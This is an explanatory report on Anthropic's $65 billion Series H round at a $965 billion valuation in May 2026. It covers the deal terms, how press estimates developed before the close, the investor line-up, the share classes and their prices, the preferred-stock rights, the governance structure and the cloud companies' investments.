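# Anthropic's $65 billion Series H at a $965 billion valuation (May 2026)

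## What Anthropic announced on 28 May 2026 and what the terms mean

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of AI models. On 28 May 2026 it announced that investors had put $65 billion into it at a valuation of $965 billion. That was more than the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival. Anthropic later sold shares to the public, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*.

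The May deal was a Series H, the eighth lettered round in which a private company sells new preferred shares to investors. It was private, meaning only investors Anthropic accepted could take part, and Anthropic had not yet published accounts.

### The company and how it earns money

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Secures $30 Billion in Historic Funding Round*, describes them as former leaders of OpenAI. Two of them run the company, Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president.

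Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". (An S-1 is the document, with audited accounts, that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, before it sells shares to the public.) A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board, so investors cannot gain control of the board by buying shares, however many they buy.

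Anthropic makes money by selling access to Claude. Software developers pay to call the models from their own programs through an application programming interface (API). Businesses and individuals pay for products that run on the models, such as the coding tool Claude Code and the workplace version, Claude for Work. Customers can also get Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest. Businesses account for about 80% of revenue, according to *Anthropic*, a research note by Rolfes (2026) for the data company PitchBook.

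Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports later financial figures from the S-1, none of which was public in May. Revenue for January to June 2026 was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.75 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that came from non-cash changes in the value of items on its books.

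### What the announcement contained

The investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. A lead investor negotiates a round's price and terms and usually takes a large part of it. Anthropic (2026) also named six co-leads, eighteen other significant investors and three makers of memory chips. It did not give a share price or, with one exception, the amounts that individual investors contributed. Orrick, the company's law firm, confirmed the next day in *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H at $965B Post-Money Valuation* (2026) that the round was complete.

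Amazon was the exception. Hyperscalers, which are companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion, and $5 billion of that was Amazon's. Anthropic did not say in the announcement who had committed the other $10 billion. The remaining $50 billion of the round was still far more than the $30 billion Anthropic had raised in February.

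Anthropic said its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion earlier in May. Anthropic (2026) had put the same measure at $14 billion in February, when it announced its previous round. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually from about a month, scaled up to a year. The company did not give its method in the announcement, but if it scaled up a single month, $47 billion a year corresponds to about $3.9 billion in that month. When a business is growing quickly, its run rate is far above its sales over the past twelve months, and a full year's revenue will match it only if the pace holds.

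Anthropic expected the money to advance its research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer), expand its compute, and scale up its products and partnerships. Compute means the chips and data centre capacity used to train and run AI models, and the industry often measures it in gigawatts of electric power. Anthropic did not say how it would divide the $65 billion among these three purposes. They differ slightly from the uses it listed in February, which were frontier research, product development and infrastructure, with no mention of safety research.

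Of the planned uses for the money, Anthropic gave the most detail about compute. It cited recent agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and the chip company Broadcom for another five, as well as access to graphics processors in two SpaceX data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

### How a priced round works

In a priced round, a company creates new shares and sells them at a fixed price. The lead investors and the company agree on what the business is worth without the new money, then divide that value by the number of existing shares to get the price of one share. The count normally includes shares promised to employees and may include shares that lenders can claim, so the two sides also have to agree on the count.

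The company then amends its charter, the founding document that it files with the state, to create the new class of shares and set out its rights. Investors pay the company, which issues them the shares. In a sale of existing shares, the money would instead go to the employee or early backer who was selling. Existing shareholders keep the same number of shares but own a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution.

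Investors get preferred stock. If the company is sold or winds up, they get their money back before common stockholders receive anything, and they can usually convert their shares into common stock if that would pay them more. This protection matters most if the company does badly, since preferred holders would convert if it later sold for more than its valuation.

The post-money valuation is the price per share in the round multiplied by all shares, counted after the new money is in. The pre-money valuation is the same figure less the new money. For the Series H:

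- Pre-money valuation: $965 billion − $65 billion = $900 billion
- Stake that the new money buys: $65 billion ÷ $965 billion = about 6.7%

The second calculation divides by the post-money figure because the new investors own part of a company that now holds their cash. Dividing by $900 billion instead gives 7.2%, the growth in the number of shares.

The $965 billion valuation is the price per share that investors agreed to pay for a small part of Anthropic, multiplied by the total number of shares. The whole company might not have sold for that amount. The valuation also treats an employee's common share as worth the same as a new preferred share, although the preferred share carries extra protection.

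### Why the 6.7% is too simple

The sum works only if all $65 billion bought shares at the same price, and it apparently did not. Forge, a marketplace for private company shares, has a listing called *Anthropic stock* that draws on company charters. It divides the Series H into four parts, which add up to the announced $65 billion but have three different prices. Two parts, worth about $59.5 billion together, were priced at $589.01 a share. The remaining $5.5 billion bought shares at $50.48 and $20.93.

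By Forge's counts, the $59.5 billion bought about 101 million shares, while the $5.5 billion bought about 163 million because it was invested at much lower prices. A valuation of $965 billion at $589.01 a share implies roughly 1.64 billion shares in total, so the Series H shares would make up about 16% of the company. Investors who paid full price would hold about 6%, and those who paid the lower prices would hold about 10%.

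The value left for everyone who held shares before the round also changes, from $900 billion to about $809 billion, because all the new shares together were worth about $156 billion at $589.01 each. These are estimates, since a charter sets the maximum number of shares a company may issue and Anthropic may have issued fewer.

Forge gives no reason for the cheaper parts. The most likely explanation is convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, sometimes at a price fixed long before the shares are issued. Suppose a backer lends $1 billion and may convert at $50 a share. The loan becomes 20 million shares, which are worth $11.8 billion if new investors are by then paying $589 a share. A new investor who puts in $1 billion at that price gets only 1.7 million shares.

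The price history fits this reading. Forge also lists shares at $20.93 in each of Anthropic's three previous lettered rounds, and Amazon received shares at $50.48 in November 2024. Both look like prices from older agreements. Outsiders cannot fully check the match because, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Anthropic filed its financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom alongside the S-1 but blacked out several of the conversion prices.

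The November offering price of $83 a share does not belong in this comparison because each share was a much smaller piece of the company. A $1.5 trillion valuation at that price implies about 18 billion shares, eleven times as many as in May.

### Four valuations in fifteen months

The Series H was the fourth lettered round Anthropic had announced since March 2025. The table gives the headline figures for each round, along with the same calculations as above. The March 2025 figures come from Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025), the September figures from Anthropic (2025), and the figures for the last two rounds from the company's announcements of February and May 2026.

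| Date | Round | Raised | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Raised ÷ post-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | $58 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $170 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $350 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $900 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |

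The last column understates the stakes because each of these rounds included some shares at $20.93. Forge also lists the March 2025 round at $4.5 billion, $1 billion more than the headline amount.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion fifteen weeks later, in May. Part of that rise is the $65 billion itself, so it is fairer to compare February's post-money valuation of $380 billion with May's pre-money valuation of $900 billion, which is about 2.4 times as high. Over the whole period in the table, the post-money valuation grew almost sixteenfold. For an investor who paid the full price in March 2025, the value of a share rose about ten and a half times, from $56.09 to $589.01, according to Forge's figures. The rest of the growth in the valuation came from an increase in the number of shares.

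### Why a Series H is rare

Companies letter their funding rounds in order, and most are bought, go public or fail long before they reach Series H. *What's rarer than a unicorn?* (Roytburg, 2026) lists Facebook, Lyft, Discord and Slack among the few that got there. Two weeks before Anthropic's round, the defence company Anduril raised a $5 billion Series H at a $61 billion valuation. Anthropic's round was 13 times as large as Anduril's, which was the largest ever for a defence technology company.

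A late series letter can mean different things. The data company Databricks went through Series I, J and K in roughly two and a half years and reached a valuation of $134 billion. The payments company Stripe raised $6.5 billion in a 2023 Series I to let employees cash out and pay their tax bills, and said it did not need the money for the business. Anthropic reached Series H quickly, exactly five years after its Series A, which Forge dates to 28 May 2021. It raised about $125 million in that first round at a valuation of $623 million. Its last three rounds all fell within nine months.

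Roytburg's headline claim that Anthropic "almost became the first $1 trillion private company ever" is doubtful. Rolfes cites a combined valuation of roughly $1.25 trillion for SpaceX and the AI company xAI from their merger, so SpaceX would have passed $1 trillion first if a value set by the two merging companies counts.

Roytburg also expected that Anthropic would almost surely never need a Series I, because it was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Four days after announcing the Series H, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, which allowed the regulator to review the accounts before the public saw them. The public version followed on 26 October. For the nearly five months in between, anyone outside the deal had to judge the $965 billion valuation largely from what Anthropic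 and its investors chose to disclose.

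## How the round grew from a reported $30 billion to $65 billion

Until 28 May, almost everything the public knew about the Series H came from journalists citing unnamed sources. Most reports in May put the round at about $30 billion, less than half the $65 billion Anthropic later announced. They were much closer on valuation. Two weeks before the close, the Financial Times reported a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, the same figure implied by Anthropic's announcement.

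### The offers of April

GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's previous round on 12 February, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Two months later, investors were making pre-emptive offers, which arrive before a company has opened a round.

Business Insider reported on 14 April that several venture capital firms had offered to invest in Anthropic at valuations as high as $800 billion, according to *Anthropic draws VC interest at up to $800 billion valuation* (Shah, 2026). The next day, Mascarenhas, Torrence and colleagues at Bloomberg reported offers at valuations of about $800 billion or higher in *Anthropic attracts investor offers at US$800 bil valuation*. Their unnamed sources said Anthropic had so far resisted the offers and might never accept the investors' terms. Anthropic declined to comment.

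By 29 April Anthropic was considering a round at a higher valuation. TechCrunch's *Sources* cited half a dozen unnamed people who described offers at $850 billion to $900 billion and expected a round of $40 billion to $50 billion. One of them said Anthropic would decide at a board meeting in May. On the same day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the talks were at a very early stage and that Anthropic had not accepted an offer. CNBC also reported talks at $900 billion, according to a headline listed by devtake.

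On 30 April, unnamed sources said Anthropic had given investors 48 hours to say how much they wanted to buy. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic potential $900B+ valuation round could happen within two weeks*, the sources still expected the round to raise about $50 billion and thought the final valuation might exceed $900 billion.

### The $30 billion plan of May

On 12 May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) reported early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of more than $900 billion before the new money. The two sides did not yet have a term sheet, which sets out a deal's main terms, but one person expected the round to close as soon as the end of the month. The New York Times gave a wider range that day, $30 billion to $50 billion at a valuation of up to $950 billion, in a story that Techmeme's *Sources* (2026) lists.

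Two days later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed terms to raise $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion. Quartz (2026), summarising the story, attributes it to two people familiar with the deal and names the same four leads that Anthropic later announced. MEXC's *Anthropic taps OpenAI-linked investors for $30B round at $900B valuation* (2026) reports that each lead had agreed to commit $2 billion or more and that Anthropic was looking for other investors to supply the rest. At the $2 billion minimum, the four leads would have supplied $8 billion of the $30 billion.

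One newspaper reported that month that the round could exceed its $30 billion target, according to *$30B Anthropic round puts IPO timing in view*. Bloomberg reported on 22 May that the round would exceed $30 billion. Aesop Academy (2026) summarised the Bloomberg story the day before the round closed and gave a post-money valuation of about $930 billion. Anthropic announced a $65 billion round the following afternoon.

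### Which reports proved right

The table compares the main reports with the announcement. In the last column, "new money" means the $50 billion that remains after subtracting the $15 billion cloud companies had committed earlier.

| Date | Report | Amount | Valuation | Compared with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Business Insider | Not given | Up to $800 billion | Too low by May |
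| 15 April | Mascarenhas and colleagues | Not given | About $800 billion or higher | Too low, though open-ended |
| 29 April | TechCrunch | $40–50 billion | $850–900 billion | Top of the range matches the new money and the pre-money valuation |
| 29 April | Bloomberg | Not given | More than $900 billion | Right for the post-money valuation |
| 30 April | TechCrunch | About $50 billion | About $900 billion, perhaps more | Right on new money; the close took four weeks instead of two |
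| 12 May | Bloomberg | At least $30 billion | More than $900 billion pre-money | Right as a minimum, and right on timing |
| 12 May | New York Times | $30–50 billion | Up to $950 billion | Top of the range matches the new money |
| 14 May | Financial Times | $30 billion | $900 billion pre-money | Right on leads and valuation; amount far too low |
| 22 May | Bloomberg | More than $30 billion | About $930 billion post-money | Right as a minimum, but far below the final amount |

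The earliest estimates of the round's size were more accurate than the later ones, which is odd because people close to a deal usually know more as it nears completion. The sources may have been counting different things. If the $40 billion to $50 billion in TechCrunch's first report included the cloud companies' $15 billion and the $30 billion reported in May did not, the two figures describe roughly the same plan, since $30 billion plus $15 billion is $45 billion. In that case, the first report's match with the final $50 billion of new money is partly luck. Or Anthropic may have agreed on a price with the lead investors for a $30 billion round and then accepted more money. The reports don't show which explanation is correct, and both could be.

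According to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Raising Over $30 Billion At $900+ Billion Valuation*, Bloomberg's sources also expected two existing backers, Founders Fund and General Catalyst, to take part. Anthropic listed General Catalyst among the significant investors but did not mention Founders Fund, which may have stayed out or invested too little to make the list.

### Where the other $35 billion came from

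If the reported $30 billion covered only new investment, the difference divides as follows:

- Reported plan: $30 billion
- Further new money: $20 billion
- Earlier commitments from cloud companies: $15 billion
- Total: $65 billion

Two details support the assumption that the $30 billion excluded the cloud money. Bloomberg's 12 May report called it "fresh financing", and the Financial Times described a round that the lead investors and others would fill between them. If the $30 billion did include the cloud money, new investment grew from $15 billion to $50 billion, and demand from other investors explains the whole increase.

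The $15 billion had already been announced before May. Roytburg noted that Amazon's $5 billion dated from April, when, according to Claw Times, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion and Google up to $40 billion. Those two maximums also happen to total $65 billion, but most of that money was conditional and did not count towards the Series H. Rijo found that the exhibits to Anthropic's S-1 tie further payments from both companies to milestones.

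The remaining $50 billion includes whatever the three memory chip makers invested. It may also include some of the $5.5 billion that bought the cheaper shares, since Forge does not say which investors received them. If the cloud companies received all the cheaper shares, other investors put the full $50 billion into shares at $589.01. If the cloud companies received none, other investors put in about $44.5 billion at that price. Both amounts are well above the reported $30 billion.

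If the cheaper shares came from convertible notes, Anthropic had received the $5.5 billion for them before the round, because lenders pay when they buy the notes. The Series H would then have brought in at most about $59.5 billion in new cash.

Adding money did not raise the headline pre-money valuation. The larger round did cost existing shareholders a larger part of the company:

| New money and cloud money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Share of the company sold |
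|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $900 billion | $930 billion | 3.2% |
| $50 billion | $900 billion | $950 billion | 5.3% |
| $65 billion | $900 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |

These percentages use the simple method and ignore the cheaper shares. The middle row matches the upper end of the New York Times report, $50 billion at a valuation of $950 billion, which suggests that its sources already had a round of this size in mind on 12 May. The final valuation was $35 billion above the $930 billion reported a week earlier only because the round was $35 billion larger, and investors' valuation of the existing business had not risen.

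### How strong the demand was

Anthropic responded to excess demand by selling more shares, and the reports suggest it turned investors away too. TechCrunch reported on 29 April, citing a single unnamed source, that one institution prepared to commit as much as $5 billion had been unable to get a meeting with Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer. When the round closed, Quartz wrote that outside demand had run well ahead of the planned raise, but it repeated the same anecdote and may have had no other evidence. None of these reports gave the total that investors asked for, so we can't calculate how far the round was oversubscribed.

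According to TechCrunch, some investors who had first backed Anthropic in 2024 or earlier were skipping the round. They already had large gains on paper, and a new share at $589.01 offered much less room for growth than their earlier purchases, so skipping the round does not show that they thought the price was too high.

Prices in the secondary market, where investors trade existing shares, give a rough independent check. The American Bazaar reported that trading on one marketplace, Caplight, implied a valuation of $688 billion in mid-April, up 75% in three months. That implies about $393 billion in January, close to the $380 billion valuation at which Anthropic raised money in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic is considering a funding round* put the secondary valuation at $1 trillion, also in April.

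The gap between $688 billion and $1 trillion shows that a single secondary price is weak evidence of Anthropic's value. Few shares change hands, the deals are private, and a buyer who cannot get into the official round may pay extra for a small holding. If the $1 trillion valuation was typical, Series H investors got a slight discount, which would help explain the demand for the round. If Caplight's $688 billion was typical, they paid a large premium over the secondary price of a few weeks earlier. In either case, secondary buyers valued Anthropic far above its February round by the time the company began talking to investors.

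In early April, Anthropic completed a tender offer, an organised purchase of existing shares, that let employees sell at a $350 billion valuation. Employees were reluctant to sell, according to Enterprise DNA. Their reluctance is weaker evidence of confidence than it may look, because outside buyers were soon paying about twice as much on Caplight.

Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast*, called the competition for secondary shares "rabid" and wrote that demand for the Series H had raised concerns about "financial shenanigans" across private markets. Private companies often restrict transfers of their shares, and an outside buyer may have no simple way to check that a seller owns the shares or has permission to sell them.

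### Why Anthropic took more than the plan

Investor demand explains why Anthropic could raise an extra $20 billion, but the company has not publicly said why it wanted the money. The nearest it has come to a reason is Rao's statement at the close that the funding would help it "serve the historic demand we are experiencing". That refers to customers' demand for Claude and would have applied equally to a $30 billion round.

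Journalists offered two explanations. The first was that Anthropic needed more computing capacity. According to Claw Times, Reuters reported on 8 May that Anthropic was considering raising tens of billions of dollars to greatly expand that capacity. The Next Web argued that Mythos, a powerful model Anthropic had unveiled in April, needed more capacity to run at scale than existing agreements provided, and that cash from a new round would let the company buy that capacity directly.

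The accounts published in October make the compute explanation plausible as long-term planning but weak as an urgent need for cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand, so it did not need the extra $20 billion to pay its bills that summer. But Mowshowitz also puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and a company signing contracts on that scale has good reason to hold cash years before the payments fall due.

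The second explanation was the approaching stock market listing. In April, TechCrunch's sources said the round might be Anthropic's last before an IPO, which Mascarenhas and colleagues said could come as soon as October. Investors therefore had a deadline, since after a listing they would have to compete with the public for shares. Anthropic also had a reason to accept money while it was available, because a listing can be delayed or fail if market conditions worsen.

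The sources had the sequence right, but the date they gave was slightly early. Anthropic closed its IPO on 20 November, together with a private placement (a sale of shares to selected investors outside the public offering). The timing is consistent with Anthropic building up cash before a listing, but also with it accepting good offers as they came.

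## The investors, the share price and the rights they bought

Investors offered more money than Anthropic had planned to take, so the company could choose among them. Apart from the cloud companies and the memory makers, it named 28 investors in the announcement, most of which already owned its shares. They bought a small part of the company, with some protection if it does badly and very little say over how it is run.

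### Who bought

The table groups the investors Anthropic named by type. The categories overlap, because hedge funds now buy into private companies and venture firms often keep shares after a company goes public.

| Kind of investor | Leads and co-leads | Other significant investors |
|---|---|---|
| Venture and other private investment firms | Sequoia, Greenoaks, ICONIQ | AMP PBC, DST Global, General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Lightspeed, NTTVC, NX1 Capital |
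| Hedge funds and firms that buy both listed and private shares | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Coatue, D1, XN | Situational Awareness LP |
| Mutual fund and asset managers | Capital Group | Baillie Gifford, Fidelity, two T. Rowe Price companies |
| State-owned or state-linked funds | GIC | MGX, Temasek |
| Trading firms | None | Jane Street, D.E. Shaw Ventures |
| Private equity and infrastructure | None | Blackstone, Brookfield |

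Sequoia, the best known of the lead investors, is a Silicon Valley venture firm that backed Apple and Google early. The other three leads, Altimeter (run by Brad Gerstner), Dragoneer (Marc Stad) and Greenoaks (Neil Mehta), specialise in technology companies that are already large.

Mutual fund managers often buy in the last private rounds before a listing, when it is hard to get many shares in a fast-growing company. They invest on behalf of ordinary savers, so some people with a pension or a fund account owned a little of Anthropic before its IPO. Jane Street is also an Anthropic customer, and Rijo found it among the case studies in the company's S-1.

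Press lists of the investors differ. Quartz counted Insight Partners as a co-lead, but Anthropic listed it among the other significant investors. Forge left GIC out of its list of key investors, although GIC published Anthropic's announcement on its website.

The only figures for individual investors are Amazon's $5 billion and the reported minimum of $2 billion for each lead investor. At $589.01 a share, $2 billion buys about 3.4 million shares, or 0.2% of the company. Four stakes of that size total less than 1%.

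According to Forge's lists, 21 of the 28 investors had also bought shares in February, including every lead and co-lead except Capital Group. They paid $259.14 a share then, so the May price of $589.01 made those shares worth about 2.3 times as much. This makes the May price a less independent judgement of Anthropic's value, because existing shareholders gain on paper from a high price even though they pay it for new shares. But the leads still invested billions of dollars of new money at that price, which they had no reason to do if they thought the shares were worth much less.

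### Investors who also backed OpenAI

Venture firms have traditionally avoided backing direct competitors. A venture investor often sits on a company's board and sees its plans, which founders do not want passed to a rival. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors in its funding round not to back five competitors, including Anthropic.

Three of the four Series H leads had already bought OpenAI shares. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Dragoneer had put $2.8 billion into an OpenAI round, and that Altimeter and Sequoia had joined it. Coatue, D1, Blackstone, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, all of which Anthropic named as Series H investors in May, had also joined that round. MGX had invested in OpenAI in 2024. Amazon backed both companies within a few months. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* lists it as an investor in OpenAI's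 $122 billion round of March 2026.

The custom made most sense when a venture firm owned a fifth of a start-up and helped to run it. An investor with 0.2% of Anthropic is more like a fund that holds both Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which is considered normal. The comparison is imperfect because private companies often give their larger shareholders figures that outsiders never see, while listed companies publish the same information to everyone. The S-1 exhibits that Rijo lists include an investors' rights agreement, which usually covers such access.

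Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's, but investors that own shares in both companies had not switched from one to the other. They thought Anthropic was worth buying at $965 billion, perhaps because they expected several AI companies to do well, or because they did not know which one would.

### Money from Singapore and Abu Dhabi

Three of the named investors have links to governments. GIC manages part of Singapore's reserves, and Temasek is an investment company owned by Singapore's government. MGX is a technology investor that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, with the state fund Mubadala as a founding partner.

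MGX is the controversial investor because Anthropic had earlier been wary of Gulf money. In March 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. The objection did not cover the whole region, and a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of the FTX shares.

In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Dario Amodei said he expected investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar to enrich dictators, which he called a real downside. He was also concerned that investors could gain soft power over Anthropic through the promise of money in future rounds. He still favoured seeking the investment. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and argued that the Gulf had $100 billion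 or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without access to that money.

Amodei also answered the charge of hypocrisy in advance. Anthropic had argued against building large AI data centres in the Gulf because it did not want authoritarian governments to control the hardware. Amodei said that accepting a purely financial investment was different. He also saw no inconsistency in arguing that nobody should do something, then reluctantly doing it if everyone else does it anyway.

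Two months later, the Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic's Series F, according to Forge, and MGX joined it in the Series G. Of the two, Anthropic listed only MGX as a Series H investor in May, though the Qatari fund may have taken part without being named.

Amodei had argued that Anthropic needed Gulf money, but that need was less obvious by May 2026. Demand for the round was strong enough that Anthropic could probably have filled it without MGX. His distinction between accepting investors' money and giving them control is easier to defend, because Series H shareholders of any nationality had little formal power over the company.

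### Four classes of share and three prices

Forge divides the Series H into four classes:

| Class | Price per share | Number of shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | $589.01 | 70.1 million | $41.29 billion |
| H-2 | $589.01 | 30.9 million | $18.20 billion |
| H-3 | $20.93 | 92.8 million | $1.94 billion |
| H-4 | $50.48 | 70.7 million | $3.57 billion |

H-1 and H-2 shares have the same price and financial terms, and Forge does not explain why there are two kinds. Perhaps only one kind carries votes. This is a guess, based on the fact that Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares now that the company is listed, and a similar split may have existed in May.

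The cheaper classes seem to be part of the $65 billion that Anthropic announced. Multiplying each class's exact share count by its price and adding the results gives $65.0004 billion. The same calculation gives $30.0004 billion for the Series G and $13.0003 billion for the Series F, which also match the announced totals. Three matches this close are very unlikely to be chance, and each one fails if the cheaper shares are left out.

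The prices also suggest that those shares came from convertible notes. Notes often convert at a discount to the price in a later round, and $50.48 is exactly 10% below the Series E price of $56.09. The Series G had a class at $233.22, 10% below that round's full price. The $20.93 price does not fit the pattern and may come from a fixed price or a cap set when the notes were issued.

Better evidence came out just before the IPO, when Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gave two conversion prices for Amazon's notes, roughly $2.09 a share for one year's purchases and $5.05 for the other's. Those are one-tenth of $20.93 and $50.48. The obvious explanation is that Anthropic split each share into ten before listing. The Series H price would then be equivalent to about $58.90, compared with the $83 at which Anthropic sold shares in November. Amazon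 also told Fortune (2026) that some of its notes had become preferred stock around the time of the Series G, which is a precedent for notes converting around a funding round.

Anthropic may not have issued all the H-3 and H-4 shares in May. A company can create a class of shares in its charter for notes that will convert later. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon still held notes after the IPO that could convert into 1.84 billion shares. Before a ten-for-one split, that would have been 184 million shares, not far from the 163 million in H-3 and H-4 together, so some of those shares may have been set aside for Amazon and not yet issued. Google also had notes that converted, so Amazon may not be the only holder. The link to convertible notes is well supported, but the public figures do not show who received the cheap shares or when.

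### What a preferred share was worth

All four classes have the same financial rights, according to Forge's record. The main one is a liquidation preference, which entitles preferred holders to get back one times the purchase price before common stockholders receive anything. The preference is non-participating, so holders must choose between taking that money and converting to common stock to share in the proceeds. With a participating preference, they would get both.

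The table shows the choice for a single share in two hypothetical sales of the company, one paying common shareholders $200 a share and the other $1,000.

| Sale pays common shareholders | Holder who paid $589.01 gets | Holder who paid $20.93 gets | A participating $589.01 share would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 a share | $589.01, by taking the money back | $200, by converting | $789.01 |
| $1,000 a share | $1,000, by converting | $1,000, by converting | $1,589.01 |

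The preference therefore mattered a great deal to investors who paid the full price. Those who had bought cheaply hardly needed it, because they would do better by converting to common stock unless the company had lost nearly all its value. A one-times, non-participating preference is standard, and it is milder for founders and employees than the alternatives. When investors doubt a valuation, they sometimes accept the headline price but ask for two or three times their money back before other shareholders are paid. The Series H investors got no such terms, which suggests that they did not accept the $965 billion valuation in exchange for hidden protection.

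Forge lists the Series H as ranking equally with the earlier preferred shares, so all of these holders would be paid together in a sale. It puts Anthropic's total funding at about $118 billion. If a sale left only $59 billion after debts, about 94% less than the May valuation, each preferred holder would get back about half of what it had paid, and common shareholders would get nothing.

The shares also carry a 6% dividend, or $35.34 a year on a $589.01 share. It is non-cumulative, so Anthropic owes it only for years when the board decides to pay one. An investor with $1 billion of shares would receive $60 million in such a year. If the board paid nothing for three years, the investor would have no claim to the missed $180 million, which Anthropic would still owe if the dividend were cumulative. In practice the right was worth almost nothing. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the S-1 in detail, titled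 a section of his commentary "There Will Be No Dividends". The right mainly stops a company from paying common shareholders without also paying preferred shareholders.

Each preferred share converts into one common share. Preferred stock normally converts automatically when a company lists, which ends the preference and the dividend right. The Series H investors had these protections for less than six months.

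### What the money did not buy

Investors could not buy control of Anthropic in the Series H. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board comes from its Class T shares, which let it elect directors and remove those it has elected. These shares have no claim on profits and no vote on other shareholder matters. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

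Just before the IPO closed, Anthropic was also to issue a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The percentage is fixed, so selling more shares to the public does not reduce it. The Class F share, too, has no claim on profits.

Suppose the board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and shareholders vote on the other three, but the founders can decide all three even if every other shareholder votes against them. An investor therefore can't elect a director the founders oppose, no matter how many ordinary shares it buys.

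The founders' share did not exist in May, and Anthropic did not mention it when announcing the round. The Series H investors knew that the trust could appoint most of the board. It is not publicly known whether they also knew that the founders would get a majority of the remaining votes. The investors' leverage was mostly informal. Anthropic expected to need much more money and would not want to alienate the people who might supply it. Amodei had worried about this kind of influence in his message about the Gulf.

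Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if they act together with employees, who received a class of shares with votes on a few matters. According to Rijo, employees who leave for a competitor lose those shares. Rijo also found two agreements that let Dario Amodei cast the votes of charities that own Anthropic stock. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company until enough of them have left, when the trust would take over. He calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" and doubts that it would then put safety first.

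## The $15 billion from Amazon and other cloud companies

Anthropic counted $15 billion from large cloud companies towards the $65 billion. Amazon supplied $5 billion of it, and Google very probably supplied most or all of the rest. Both companies rent computing capacity to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own cloud customers and develop models that compete with it, so their reasons for investing differ from a venture firm's. Critics call such deals circular.

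### Amazon paid $5 billion twice

The $5 billion that Amazon invested in April, the month Roytburg gave for its Series H investment, went into a different round. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for January to March, disclosed that the company had just bought $5 billion of non-voting preferred stock in Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon's next quarterly report identified those shares as Series G, the round Anthropic had announced in February, and disclosed another $5 billion investment in Series H shares.

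AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the April agreement gave it an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future rounds, and that it used the option in the Series H. Anthropic's phrase "previously committed" is slightly imprecise, because Amazon had no obligation to buy Series H shares. It had promised to make up to $20 billion available on certain conditions, and whatever it invested through the option reduced that total.

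| When | What Amazon bought | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to end of 2025 | Convertible notes | $8 billion |
| April 2026 | Series G preferred stock | $5 billion |
| By the end of June 2026 | Series H preferred stock | $5 billion |
| Total | | $18 billion |

### Who supplied the other $10 billion

Komo, a company directory, is the only source here that names Google. It cites Anthropic's announcement, but Anthropic did not name Google there, so the directory is weak evidence.

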